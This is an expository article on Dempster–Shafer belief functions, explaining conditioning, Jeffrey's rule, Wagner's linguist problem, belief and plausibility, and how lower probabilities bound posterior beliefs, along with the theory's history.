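# Dempster's rule of combination and lower probabilities that bound posterior belief

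## Background: evidence that bears on a question indirectly

Dempster–Shafer theory, also called the theory of belief functions, is a mathematical account of reasoning under uncertainty. It gives each proposition a lower and an upper probability, whereas ordinary probability theory gives it a single one. The statistician Arthur Dempster published the central construction in 1967, and Glenn Shafer recast it as a theory of evidence in a 1976 book. The theory's best-known part is Dempster's rule of combination, which merges two independent bodies of evidence.

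The construction suits evidence that bears on a question indirectly. Wagner and Tonn (1993, online edition 2013), in *Constructing Lower Probabilities*, describe someone who wants probabilities for a set of possibilities too far removed from experience to assess directly. The person therefore looks for a related set that is easier to assess. If each possibility in the related set implied exactly one in the first, the probabilities would carry over. Often it implies only that the truth is one of several, so the probabilities for the related set limit those for the first without determining them.

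### Conditioning

A person's *prior*, written p, is the assignment of probabilities before the new evidence comes in. The *posterior*, q, is the assignment afterwards. The *conditional probability* of A given E is the share of E's probability that belongs to cases where A is true as well:

p(A|E) = p(A and E) / p(E)

The standard way to get from p to q is *conditioning*. When a person learns that E is true, their new probability of A is their old conditional probability of A given E, so q(A) = p(A|E). Conditioning sets the probabilities of possibilities outside E to zero and scales up those inside E proportionally so that they sum to 1. Suppose an object is red, blue or green with probability 0.2 each, or yellow with probability 0.4. If a reliable witness reports only "green or blue", conditioning raises the probabilities of green and blue to 0.5 each.

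In *Changing your Mind; Conditioning*, Richard Jeffrey says that updating old probabilities p to new probabilities q by conditioning on E is correct exactly when two conditions hold. The first is certainty, q(E) = 1. The second is rigidity, q(A|E) = p(A|E) for every A, which means that learning E does not change the relative probabilities within E. Jeffrey's jelly bean example shows that certainty is not enough. Half of the green beans in a bag are lime and half are mint. Someone draws a bean and sees that it is green, but also sees its shade, and mint is twice as common as lime among beans of that shade. The probability of mint is now 2/3, although conditioning on "green" would give 1/2. If the person had only been told by telegram that the bean was green, 1/2 would have been right.

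Testimony needs similar care, because a person can learn more from a statement than the fact it reports. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, discuss a puzzle in which two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will die, and a asks the jailer to name one of the others who will die. Suppose a knows that the jailer avoids saying "c" whenever possible. If the jailer says "c", a can infer that b will live, since otherwise the jailer would have said "b". Conditioning only on the fact that c will die would have given a an even chance of living.

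### Jeffrey's rule

Evidence often changes probabilities without making anything certain. In a textbook example by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, which Jacobs (2018) works through in detail in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, someone glimpses a coloured object in a dimly lit room. The person thinks it was probably one of the darker colours, and assigns probability 0.7 to "green or blue" and 0.3 to "red or yellow". The glimpse doesn't establish any proposition about the colour that the person could condition on. In principle, the person could have listed beforehand every visual impression the glimpse might produce, with a probability for each, and then conditioned on the one that occurred, but hardly anyone has such a list.

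Jeffrey's rule does without it. The rule applies to a *partition*, a set of propositions E₁, E₂, … of which exactly one is true. The person settles on a new probability for each cell of the partition and computes everything else from

q(A) = Σ q(Eᵢ) p(A|Eᵢ)

Rigidity is again the justification, and here it must hold within every cell. The glimpse can change the cells' probabilities, but it must not change the proportions within them. Green and blue were equally probable before the glimpse, so they split the 0.7 evenly. Yellow was twice as probable as red, so yellow gets 0.2 of the 0.3 and red gets 0.1.

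| Colour | Prior | After a reliable report of "green or blue" | After the glimpse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Blue | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Green | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Yellow | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |

Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which one cell gets probability 1.

Rigidity has to be judged for each glimpse, and here one could dispute it. Yellow is lighter than red, so an impression of something dark might well shift the odds between those two as well. The partition would then be too coarse, and red and yellow would need separate cells. Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, argues that the rule is not always safe even when rigidity holds, because some sequences of uncertain observations can foreseeably lead its user astray, although none of the observations is misleading.

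The 0.7 can be interpreted in two ways. Jeffrey's rule treats it as the person's final probability for "green or blue", with the prior already taken into account. A rival method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl treats 0.7 and 0.3 as the strength of the evidence from the glimpse alone and multiplies them into the prior. Jacobs applies Pearl's method to the same numbers and gets 7/23 each for green and blue. Their total is about 0.61, which is below 0.7 because the prior favoured red and yellow.

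Jeffrey's rule can already handle some indirect evidence. *Changing your Mind; Conditioning* gives the example of a pathologist who examines a tissue sample and assigns probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 to three diagnoses. The pathologist's probabilities that the patient will live another five years, given each diagnosis, are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Jeffrey's rule then gives a survival probability of 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 1/6 + 0.9 × 1/2, or about 0.68. The tissue sample bears on survival only through the diagnosis, and the calculation works because the pathologist has a probability of survival given each diagnosis.

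### The linguist problem

Carl Wagner, a mathematician at the University of Tennessee, devised a case in which those links are missing. It comes from Wagner (1992), in *Generalized probability kinematics*. Someone meets a native of a foreign country and wonders who this person is. There are four possibilities, and together they make up the *outcome set* X. Going by population statistics, and treating the stranger as a random inhabitant, the listener starts from this prior:

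| Outcome | Prior p |
|---|---|
| Catholic northerner | 0.2 |
| Catholic southerner | 0.3 |
| Protestant northerner | 0.4 |
| Protestant southerner | 0.1 |

The stranger then says something in the local language. Several phrases sound alike, and the listener cannot be sure which one it was. After some thought the listener assigns probabilities, written u, to four candidates, which form the *related set* Y:

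| What the phrase may have been | Probability u | Who might say it |
|---|---|---|
| A traditional Catholic piety | 0.4 | Catholics from either region |
| An epithet uncomplimentary to Protestants | 0.3 | Catholics from either region |
| A harmless southern regionalism | 0.2 | Southerners of either faith |
| Slang in use throughout the country | 0.1 | Anyone |

How should the listener now revise the prior over the four kinds of speaker?

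Jeffrey's rule needs a partition, and there are two ways to try to supply one. The first is to use the groups in the last column: Catholics, southerners, and everybody. These groups overlap, since a Catholic southerner belongs to all three. The numbers also don't determine the probability that the speaker is Catholic. The piety and the epithet are both evidence that the speaker is Catholic, but a Catholic could also have used the regionalism or the slang, and the listener has no figure for how likely that is.

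The second way is to use the phrases themselves, which do form a partition because the stranger uttered exactly one of them. But the rule then requires the probability that the speaker is, say, a Protestant northerner given that the phrase was slang. The pathologist had such probabilities, whereas Wagner's listener knows only which speakers could have used each phrase. With statistics on how often each sort of inhabitant uses each phrase, the listener could assign probabilities to pairs of speaker and phrase and calculate from those. Caprio and Gong similarly point out in *Dynamic Precise and Imprecise Probability Kinematics* (2021) that Bayes' rule could also handle the cases for which Jeffrey designed his rule, but only after the set of possibilities is enlarged.

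The numbers in u have the same status as the 0.7 in Jeffrey's treatment of the glimpse. In *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (Wagner 1992, online edition 2013), the person assesses u from the new evidence together with everything known before, so the probability of each phrase already reflects the population figures. On Wagner's account, such evidence sets a lower bound on the posterior probability of each proposition about the speaker, whereas Jeffrey's rule would have required exact values for some of them.

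### Lower and upper probability

A dinner invitation illustrates such a lower bound. A club has invited its 100 members to dinner. Forty-five have promised to come, 30 have declined, and 25 have not answered. If everyone who has answered keeps to their answer, what is the probability that a member picked at random will attend?

The probability that a member chosen at random will come is at least 0.45, since 45 of the 100 members are certain to come, and at most 0.70, if every silent member comes too. The *lower probability* of a proposition is the smallest value that the information allows, and the *upper probability* is the largest. The upper probability of coming is 1 minus the lower probability of staying away, here 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. But the lower probabilities of a proposition and its denial need not add up to 1. Here 0.45 and 0.30 add up to 0.75, and the remaining 0.25 is the share of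 members who have not replied.

The range from 0.45 to 0.70 reflects missing replies and is not a margin of error. More replies will narrow it, but recounting the existing ones will not. No value in the range is a best estimate on this information alone. An organiser could settle on 0.575 by assuming that half of the silent members will come, but the replies do not support that assumption.

Lower and upper probabilities can also be read as betting prices, an interpretation Wagner and Tonn take from the statistician Peter Walley. The lower probability is the highest price a person would pay for a ticket worth one unit if the proposition is true, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which they would sell one. At prices in between, the person neither buys nor sells. Someone whose probabilities are single numbers has the same price for buying and selling.

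### Where the theory came from

Dempster arrived at these bounds from a dispute over the statistician R. A. Fisher's *fiducial argument*, a way of getting probabilities for an unknown quantity from data without assuming a prior. Fisher proposed it in 1930 and was still defending it in a 1956 book, but few colleagues were convinced. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, recalls that John Tukey, a leading statistician at Princeton, tried to put Fisher's various fiducial arguments in order in a 1958 lecture series and wrote in the notes: "I see no justified general conclusions." The argument also required continuous data, so it failed for something as simple as counting successes in a run of trials.

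Dempster studied under Tukey and joined Harvard's new statistics department in 1958. According to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Arthur P. Dempster*, an obituary by the statistician Ruobin Gong, he read Fisher's book in the early 1960s and found the idea attractive but technically deficient. He responded with a series of papers between 1966 and 1968. "Upper and lower probabilities induced by a multivalued mapping" (1967) contains the construction that Wagner later applied to the linguist, and "A generalization of Bayesian inference" (1968) explains how the new bounds relate to ordinary posteriors. According to Gong, the core of the work was a third category of probability, "don't know", in addition to "for" and "against". In the dinner invitation example, the probabilities for, against and don't know are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. The French mathematician Gustave Choquet had already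 described set functions of this kind in 1953, in a more general setting.

Shafer took Dempster's course at Harvard in the spring of 1971 and began studying Dempster's papers intensively that summer. Shafer was interested less in the statistics than in the calculus, which seemed to fit any kind of evidence, including testimony. Shafer's 1973 doctoral dissertation renamed the lower probabilities "degrees of belief" and reserved the word "probability" for objective chances. *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* followed in 1976. Dempster praised it for freeing the theory from the narrow setting of random sampling, and researchers in artificial intelligence and engineering widely adopted the theory. The new name also started a lasting disagreement. Halpern shows in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* that every belief function is mathematically a lower probability, but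 adds that it can be understood in other ways.

Wagner's 1992 papers connected Dempster's construction with Jeffrey's question of how to revise a prior, and the 1993 paper with Tonn extended the construction to other kinds of partial information. Dempster became far better known for the EM algorithm, a method for fitting statistical models to incomplete data, which appeared in a 1977 paper with Nan Laird and Donald Rubin. But according to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics obituary, he spent the last two decades of his active research mainly on the theory of belief functions and considered it his most important work. He died on January 30, 2026, at the age of 96, according to the Harvard Department of Statistics' *Arthur P. Dempster Obituary* (2026).

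## From a probability on related possibilities to belief and plausibility

When each possibility in the related set Y implies exactly one outcome in X, the probability of a proposition A about X is the total probability of the members of Y that imply an outcome in A. Suppes and Zanotti (1977), in *On Using Random Relations to Generate Upper and Lower Probabilities*, give the example of a hundred coin flips. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, but someone who only cares about the number of heads can work with 101 outcomes. The probability of 50 heads is the total probability of the sequences with 50 heads.

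The linguist problem would be equally easy if only one kind of speaker used each phrase. Suppose only Catholic northerners used the piety, only Catholic southerners the epithet, only Protestant southerners the regionalism and only Protestant northerners the slang. The listener could then transfer the probabilities of the phrases, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, to the four kinds of speaker, and the probability that the speaker is Catholic would be 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. In Wagner's version no phrase identifies a single kind of speaker, so the listener needs a different construction.

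### Mass, belief and plausibility

Dempster (1967), in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, starts from a mapping that sends each y to a set of outcomes instead of a single one. Here this is the *compatibility mapping* Γ, and Γ(y) is the set of outcomes in X that are compatible with y. For the linguist problem it looks like this:

- Γ(piety) = Γ(epithet) = {Catholic northerner, Catholic southerner}
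- Γ(regionalism) = {Catholic southerner, Protestant southerner}
- Γ(slang) = X, all four kinds of speaker

Each Γ(y) must contain at least one outcome. In his own definition, Dempster also allows a y that is compatible with no outcome, such as a phrase that nobody in the country would use, but he then discards it and rescales the other probabilities so that they sum to 1.

The listener next groups the phrases by their compatible sets. The *mass function* m gives each set E the total probability of those y whose compatible set is exactly E:

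m(E) = u({y : Γ(y) = E})

The piety and the epithet have the same compatible set, so their probabilities add up:

m(Catholic) = 0.7, m(southerner) = 0.2, m(X) = 0.1

All other subsets of X have mass 0. The three subsets with positive mass are the *focal sets*.

The mass of a set, or proposition, is the probability that the evidence supports exactly that proposition and nothing more specific (Denœux, 2021, *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*), not the probability of the set itself. The 0.2 on "southerner" is the probability that the phrase restricts the speaker to southerners and no further. It leaves out the southerners who might have uttered the piety.

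Two sums over the masses then give the bounds for any proposition A:

Bel(A) = Σ m(E), over the focal sets E that lie wholly inside A

Pl(A) = Σ m(E), over the focal sets E that overlap A

In the linguist problem, *belief*, Bel(A), is the probability that the phrase implies A, and *plausibility*, Pl(A), is the probability that the phrase is compatible with A. These are Shafer's names for Dempster's lower and upper probabilities. Dempster treats each mass as probability that could go to any outcome in its focal set, so Bel(A) is the amount that must go to outcomes in A, and Pl(A) is the most that could. As in the dinner invitation example, Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A), because any focal set that doesn't overlap A is contained in not A.

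The proposition "northerner" has belief 0 because none of the three focal sets consists only of northerners. Its plausibility is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 because only the Catholic set and X include northerners. The table gives the same calculation for other propositions, next to the prior.

| Proposition | Prior p | Bel | Pl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Protestant | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Northerner | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
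| Southerner | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Catholic northerner | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Catholic southerner | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Protestant northerner | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Protestant southerner | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Catholic or southerner | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |

Some of these bounds exclude the prior probabilities. Protestant northerners are the largest group in the population, with a prior of 0.4, but the slang is the only phrase they might have used, so their probability can be at most 0.1. The probability of "Catholic" has to rise from 0.5 to at least 0.7. But the prior of 0.6 for "northerner" already lies within its bounds. The *credal set* is the set of probability functions that satisfy all the bounds.

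The related set can also concern the source of the evidence. In an example from Denœux, Peter, John and Mary are the three suspects in a murder. A witness reports seeing a man, but this witness is drunk 20% of the time, and a drunk witness's report is uninformative. Here Y has two members, "sober" and "drunk". "Sober" is compatible with Peter and John, and "drunk" with all three suspects. The mass is therefore 0.8 on {Peter, John} and 0.2 on the whole set. Mary's interval is [0, 0.2]. The 0.2 is not the probability that Mary did it, because a drunk witness may still have seen a man.

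### Why belief does not add up

Ordinary probabilities are *additive*, meaning that if two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Belief is not additive. "Catholic northerner" and "Catholic southerner" each have belief 0, yet "Catholic" has belief 0.7. The piety and the epithet are evidence that the speaker is Catholic but not evidence about the speaker's region, so their mass stays on the pair of outcomes.

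For two mutually exclusive propositions A and B, the belief in "A or B" is at least the sum of their beliefs, and its plausibility is at most the sum of their plausibilities. The beliefs in "Catholic" and "Protestant" add up to 0.7 and their plausibilities to 1.3, because the regionalism and the slang, which together have probability 0.3, count towards both plausibilities but neither belief. If every focal set contained a single outcome, as in the tidier country, belief and plausibility would be equal, and both would be an ordinary probability.

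The gap between Pl(A) and Bel(A) is the total mass of the focal sets that contain outcomes both inside and outside A, so it is the probability that the evidence leaves A undecided. The gap is 0.3 for "Catholic" and 0.8 for "northerner", because only the regionalism shows which region the speaker is from.

A wide gap differs from a probability near one half. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* treats the gap as a measure of ignorance and illustrates it with a bag of 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 70 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The colour drawn is uncertain, but the probability of red is exactly 0.3, so there is no ignorance about how probable red is. For blue, the bounds are 0 and 0.7.

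The gap between belief and plausibility can be wide even when the probabilities over Y are beyond dispute. In an example from Suppes and Zanotti, an observer flips a new coin and a badly worn one and counts the heads. The observer always reads the new coin correctly but may misread the worn one. However the worn coin lands, the count may be one or two if the new coin lands heads, and zero or one if it lands tails. Both coins are fair, so each of the four results has probability 1/4. But all four are compatible with a count of one and none guarantees it, so "the observer counts one head" has belief 0 and plausibility 1. A strict Bayesian would close the gap by adding a probability of misreading the worn coin. Suppes and Zanotti have in mind people who don't think that every source of error should get a probability.

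### Ignorance and uniform probability

Putting all the mass on X gives the widest possible bounds. Every proposition that could be either true or false then has belief 0 and plausibility 1. This would happen if the listener were sure that the phrase was slang. Any prior fits inside these bounds, so the listener could keep the population figures unchanged.

A traditional way to represent ignorance is the *principle of indifference*, which gives all outcomes equal probability. The probabilities then depend on how finely one divides the outcomes. Someone who knows nothing about the speaker and distinguishes only Catholics from Protestants would give "Catholic" a probability of 1/2. If they split the Protestants into northerners and southerners, the probability of "Catholic" drops to 1/3, although they have learned nothing new. Putting all the mass on X instead gives "Catholic" the interval [0,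 1] both before and after the split.

Denœux gives a numerical version, the wine/water paradox. A liquid is a mixture of wine and water, and we know only that the ratio of wine to water lies between 1/3 and 3. If every value in that range is equally probable, the probability that the ratio is at most 2 is (2 − 1/3)/(3 − 1/3) = 5/8. We could equally well start from the ratio of water to wine, which also lies between 1/3 and 3. The same proposition is then that this ratio is at least 1/2, and its probability is (3 − 1/2)/(3 − 1/3) = 15/16. Defenders of the principle can reply that the choice of outcomes and variables is part of what a person knows, and that one should use the finest division available. Denœux answers that any division can be made finer, and that in a case like this the choice between the two ratios looks arbitrary.

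Equal probabilities can also lead to unjustified confidence. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* discusses a point by the philosopher Henry Kyburg about a coin of unknown bias. If someone gives heads a probability of 1/2 on every toss and treats the tosses as independent, they must be more than 99.9% sure that a million tosses will produce between 498,000 and 502,000 heads. Someone who has no idea how biased the coin is should not be that sure.

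People's bets on the bag of marbles show a similar pattern. Most would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. The lower bounds fit both, since they are 0.3 for red and 0 for blue, and 0.7 for "blue or yellow" and 0.3 for "red or yellow". But this is evidence about how people bet, and a Bayesian can reply that they are making a mistake.

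Suppes and Zanotti think that representing ignorance by [0, 1] is often more natural than using a uniform prior, but they point out that it gives Bayes' theorem no useful prior information. If each hypothesis has a lower probability of 0, a version of the theorem that multiplies lower probabilities gives 0 again, whatever the evidence. The version with upper probabilities only ranks the hypotheses by how well each predicts the evidence. Someone who starts from complete ignorance therefore needs another rule for learning from evidence.

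### Monotonicity

Although belief is not additive, it obeys strict rules. For an ordinary probability, p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B), where the subtraction corrects for counting the overlap twice. For belief, the equals sign becomes an inequality:

Bel(A or B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) − Bel(A and B)

This is because the right-hand side counts every focal set that lies inside A or inside B once, while the left-hand side also counts any focal set that lies inside "A or B" but inside neither A nor B. For "Catholic" and "southerner" there are no such sets, so both sides equal 0.9. For "northerner" and "southerner" the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.2, because the Catholic set and X each include people from both regions.

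A function that satisfies this inequality for all pairs of propositions is *two-monotone*. There is a corresponding inequality for three propositions:

Bel(A or B or C) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) + Bel(C) − Bel(A and B) − Bel(A and C) − Bel(B and C) + Bel(A and B and C)

The same counting argument works here. A focal set that lies inside all three propositions is counted three times in the single terms, subtracted three times in the pair terms and added once in the last term, for a net count of one. The pattern continues for four or more propositions, with the same alternating signs. A function that satisfies the inequalities for every number of propositions is *infinitely monotone*. Wagner and Tonn note that Choquet called such a function an infinitely monotone capacity and Shafer called it a belief function.

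### Recovering the masses

Anyone who has the full list of beliefs can work back to the masses. A single outcome contains no smaller nonempty set, so its mass is the same as its belief. The mass of a pair is the belief in the pair minus the beliefs in its two members. In general, one adds and subtracts the beliefs of all the subsets H of E:

m(E) = Σ (−1)^|E−H| Bel(H)

Here |E−H| is the number of outcomes in E that are not in H, so removing an outcome from H flips the sign. This formula is called *Möbius inversion*.

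For the linguist, the mass of "Catholic" is 0.7 − 0 − 0 = 0.7. The calculation for the mass of X starts with Bel(X) = 1. The four sets of three outcomes have beliefs 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0, and subtracting their total of 1.8 leaves −0.8. The only pairs with positive belief are "Catholic" and "southerner", and adding their total of 0.9 gives 0.1. The single outcomes all have belief 0, so the mass of X is 0.1, which matches the probability of the slang.

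Mass, belief and plausibility are therefore three ways of writing down the same information, and each contains more than an ordinary probability function does. With four outcomes, a probability function has three numbers that one can choose freely, since the fourth must bring the total to 1. A mass function has 14, because it assigns a number to each of the 15 nonempty subsets and these must also total 1.

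The inversion does not recover the original phrases, because the piety and the epithet merged into a single mass of 0.7, and Bel does not show that it came from 0.4 and 0.3. But we can always construct a related set that would have produced the same beliefs. Pichon (2025), in *Introduction to the theory of belief functions*, constructs one by using the subsets of X as the members of Y, with u(E) = m(E) and Γ(E) = E. For the linguist, this means replacing the four phrases with three messages, "Catholic", "southerner" and "no information", with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

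This works for any infinitely monotone function that assigns 0 to the empty set and 1 to X. It could fail only by producing a negative mass, which the monotonicity inequalities rule out. For any set E with at least two outcomes, the sets formed by removing one outcome from E together cover E. The monotonicity inequality for these sets bounds Bel(E) from below by an alternating sum of Bel over smaller subsets of E. Bel(E) minus that sum is the Möbius formula for m(E), so m(E) cannot be negative. Suppes and Zanotti state the general theorem that a lower probability comes from a probability and a multivalued mapping if and only if it is infinitely monotone.

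### Lower probabilities that no mapping can produce

Some reasonable lower probabilities fail this test. Suppose there are three outcomes, a, b and c, and a person will say only that none of them is more probable than the other two together. Each outcome then has probability at most 1/2. A single outcome could have probability 0, if the other two had 1/2 each. A pair must have at least 1/2, because the third outcome can't have more than 1/2. The lower probabilities are 0 for each single outcome, 1/2 for each pair and 1 for the whole set.

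Dempster used these numbers to show that his construction does not cover every lower probability. The lower probability they define is two-monotone. For the pairs {a, b} and {b, c}, for example, the inequality requires 1 ≥ 1/2 + 1/2 − 0, which just holds. But the corresponding inequality for all three pairs requires 1 ≥ 3/2, which is false. Möbius inversion gives each pair a mass of 1/2, which makes 3/2 in total, so the whole set must get 1 − 3/2 = −1/2. In Dempster's construction, this mass would have to be the probability of a group of elements in the related set, and a probability cannot be negative.

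As Wagner notes, a lower probability has a negative mass somewhere exactly when it is not infinitely monotone. Chateauneuf and Jaffray (1989) described the inverted masses for each degree of monotonicity in *Some Characterizations of Lower Probabilities and Other Monotone Capacities*.

Other lower probabilities violate even the two-event inequality. In an example from *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, a person cannot decide between two probability functions on the outcomes a, b, c and d. One gives each outcome 1/4, and the other gives a and c 1/2 each. The lower probability of a proposition is the smaller of its two values, which is 1/2 for {a, b}, 1/2 for {b, c}, 0 for {b} and 3/4 for {a, b, c}. The inequality would require at least 1 for {a, b, c}. In 1967 Dempster did not know whether lower probabilities of this kind could violate it. According to Suppes and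 Zanotti, the bounds that arise in practice from approximate measurement are generally not even two-monotone.

Dempster conceded that the restriction might seem undesirable to readers who think of probabilities as guides to betting. To them, any set of probability functions closed under mixing seems a defensible state of opinion, whether or not some related set could have produced it. He accepted the restriction because bounds that come from a single probability function u allow a stricter logic for conditioning and for combining independent sources of information. He regarded this stricter logic as the most attractive feature of the approach.

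## In what sense the lower probability bounds the posterior

In the linguist problem, the belief of 0.7 in "Catholic" is the probability that the stranger said something that only Catholics say. But the listener wants a posterior q over the four kinds of speaker, which the definition of belief does not involve. In 1992 Wagner connected the two with a theorem about joint probabilities for speakers and phrases.

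### Compatible joint probabilities

A *joint probability* Q assigns a number Q(x, y) to every pair of an outcome x in X and a possibility y in Y. The linguist problem has 16 such pairs, for example "Catholic northerner, slang". Summing Q over the phrases gives the *X-marginal*, which is a probability for each kind of speaker. Summing over the speakers gives the *Y-marginal*, a probability for each phrase.

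Wagner calls Q compatible with the evidence if it meets two conditions. First, its Y-marginal must be u, so the probabilities of the four pairs that include piety must add up to 0.4, and likewise for the other phrases. Second, Q(x, y) must be 0 whenever x is not in Γ(y), so "Protestant northerner, piety" gets 0. This condition sets six of the 16 pairs to 0. The other ten can take any probabilities that give each phrase its correct total.

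The theorem is that the X-marginals of the compatible joint probabilities make up exactly the credal set, which is the set of probability functions q with q(A) ≥ Bel(A) for every A. For each A, the lowest value of q(A) in this set is Bel(A), and the highest is Pl(A).

Each mass can be divided in any way among the members of its focal set. The listener has 0.7 to divide between Catholic northerners and Catholic southerners, 0.2 to divide between the two kinds of southerner, and 0.1 to divide among all four kinds of speaker. Every division gives a posterior that fits the evidence, and every posterior that satisfies the bounds comes from some division.

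No compatible Q goes below the bound. If a phrase implies A, all of its probability must go to speakers in A. The phrases that imply A have a total probability of Bel(A), so q(A) is at least Bel(A). Some compatible Q also reaches the bound. Every phrase that doesn't imply A is compatible with at least one speaker outside A, and if we give its whole probability to such a speaker, q(A) = Bel(A).

To prove the converse, suppose q respects all the bounds, and treat q(x) as the amount of sand that outcome x can hold. Put as much sand as possible into the outcomes, placing sand from each focal set only in that set's members. If some sand from a focal set E is left over, build a set A of outcomes, starting with the members of E. Whenever an outcome in A holds sand from another focal set F, add all the members of F to A, until there are no more to add.

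Every outcome in A is full, because if one still had room, we could shift sand along the chain of focal sets that led to it and place more of the leftover sand, and we have already placed as much as possible. Together the outcomes in A therefore hold q(A), and all of that sand came from focal sets inside A. E is also inside A and still has sand left over, so the focal sets inside A have a total mass greater than q(A). Then Bel(A) > q(A), which contradicts the assumption that q respects the bounds, so there can be no leftover sand. To get Q, we split the sand that each outcome received from a focal set among the phrases with that compatible set, in proportion to their probabilities.

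The converse means that u and Γ contain no information about the posterior beyond the bounds. Some kinds of evidence do contain more. Halpern's *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* compares two bags of 100 marbles. The first has at most 50 blue and at most 50 yellow marbles, and the second has equal numbers of blue and yellow. Both bags give the same lower and upper probability for every proposition about the colour drawn, but the bounds do not show that blue and yellow are equally probable in the second bag.

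### Two posteriors that fit the same evidence

Here are two posteriors that the listener could adopt without violating any bound:

| Outcome | Mostly northern | Entirely southern |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic northerner | 0.7 | 0 |
| Catholic southerner | 0 | 1 |
| Protestant northerner | 0.1 | 0 |
| Protestant southerner | 0.2 | 0 |

The mostly northern posterior gives all the Catholic mass to northerners, the southerner mass to Protestants and the slang mass to Protestant northerners. The entirely southern one gives everything to Catholic southerners, who could have used any of the four phrases. The probability of "northerner" is 0.8 in the first and 0 in the second. Nothing in u or Γ rules out the second, though it would be strange to become certain that the stranger is a Catholic southerner after hearing one ambiguous phrase. Narrowing the choice takes a further judgement, such as whether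 the population figures still apply within each focal set.

A posterior must lie within the bounds for every proposition, including those that cover several outcomes. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for Catholic northerners, 0 for Catholic southerners, 0.1 for Protestant northerners and 0.3 for Protestant southerners. Each number lies between the belief and plausibility of its own outcome. But the Protestants together get 0.4, which exceeds their plausibility of 0.3. The total is too high because it counts the 0.1 from the slang twice, once for each kind of Protestant.

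### Bounds on expected values

Suppose the listener will receive a payment that depends on who the stranger is. It is 10 for a Catholic northerner, 4 for a Catholic southerner, 0 for a Protestant northerner and 2 for a Protestant southerner. Each posterior in the credal set gives an expected payment, and the lowest of these is

lower expectation = Σ m(E) × (least payment in E)

This is because the worst division assigns each mass to the member of its focal set with the smallest payment. The upper expectation uses the greatest payment in each focal set.

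| Focal set | Mass | Least payment | Greatest payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic | 0.7 | 4 | 10 |
| Southerner | 0.2 | 2 | 4 |
| X | 0.1 | 0 | 10 |

The lower expectation is 2.8 + 0.4 + 0 = 3.2, and the upper expectation is 7 + 0.8 + 1 = 8.8. The mostly northern posterior gives 7.4 and the entirely southern one gives 4. Belief in A is the lower expectation of a payment of 1 if A is true and 0 otherwise.

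We can get the same answer by adding the beliefs that the payment is at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to 10. These beliefs are 0.9 for the first two amounts, 0.7 for the next two, and 0 for the rest, so the sum is 3.2. Suppes and Zanotti (1989), in *Conditions on Upper and Lower Probabilities to Imply Probabilities*, study this sum for lower probabilities in general. The lower value of two payments together should never be less than the sum of their separate lower values, and Suppes and Zanotti show that this holds exactly when the lower probability is two-monotone. Belief functions are two-monotone, so they always satisfy this condition.

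### Bounds as betting prices

On Walley's betting interpretation, the listener would pay up to 0.7 for a ticket worth 1 if the stranger is Catholic. The listener would buy the payment scheme above for up to 3.2 and sell it for 8.8 or more.

A set of buying prices *avoids sure loss* if no combination of purchases at those prices loses money in every outcome. Suppose the listener pays 0.7 for a ticket on "Catholic" but still pays the prior's price of 0.5 for a ticket on "Protestant". The two tickets cost 1.2 and return exactly 1, so the listener loses 0.2 whether the stranger is Catholic or Protestant. Wagner and Tonn cite Walley's result that prices avoid sure loss if and only if some probability function gives every proposition at least its buying price. The "if" direction holds because no purchase has a negative expected gain under such a function, so the purchases together cannot lose money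 in every outcome. Prices set by belief always avoid sure loss, because at least one compatible joint probability always exists.

Avoiding sure loss doesn't guarantee that a person's prices are consistent with each other. Suppes and Zanotti give an example with four mutually exclusive events, a, b, c and d, in which each event has a lower probability of 0 and the union of any two has lower and upper probabilities of 1/2. Giving each event a probability of 1/4 satisfies all these bounds, so there is no sure loss. But a person with these prices could buy tickets on "a or b" and "a or c" and sell one on "b or c", for a net cost of 1/2. Together, the three tickets pay 2 if a happens and nothing otherwise. The person is in effect willing to pay 1/4 for a ticket on a, although their stated price for it is 0.

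Walley calls prices *coherent* when they have no such gaps. This requires each proposition's price to be its minimum probability among all the probability functions that respect the prices. Wagner's theorem shows that belief also meets this stronger requirement.

The *Dutch book argument* for ordinary probability shows that a person whose betting prices break the rules of probability can be made to lose for certain. It assumes that the person will buy and sell each ticket at the same price. Halpern notes that buying and selling prices differ in the stock market, and that a similar argument without the assumption leads to lower and upper probabilities.

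In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer also sees no reason why a person should have to name a single price, but he considers Walley's interpretation incomplete as a theory of evidence because it doesn't explain what evidence the prices are based on. In the linguist problem, u and Γ explain the prices for speakers, but only by assuming that the listener already has single prices for the phrases.

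### What the bound takes for granted

The bound depends on u, Γ and X all being right. If any of them is wrong, the theorem still holds, but for the wrong set of joint probabilities.

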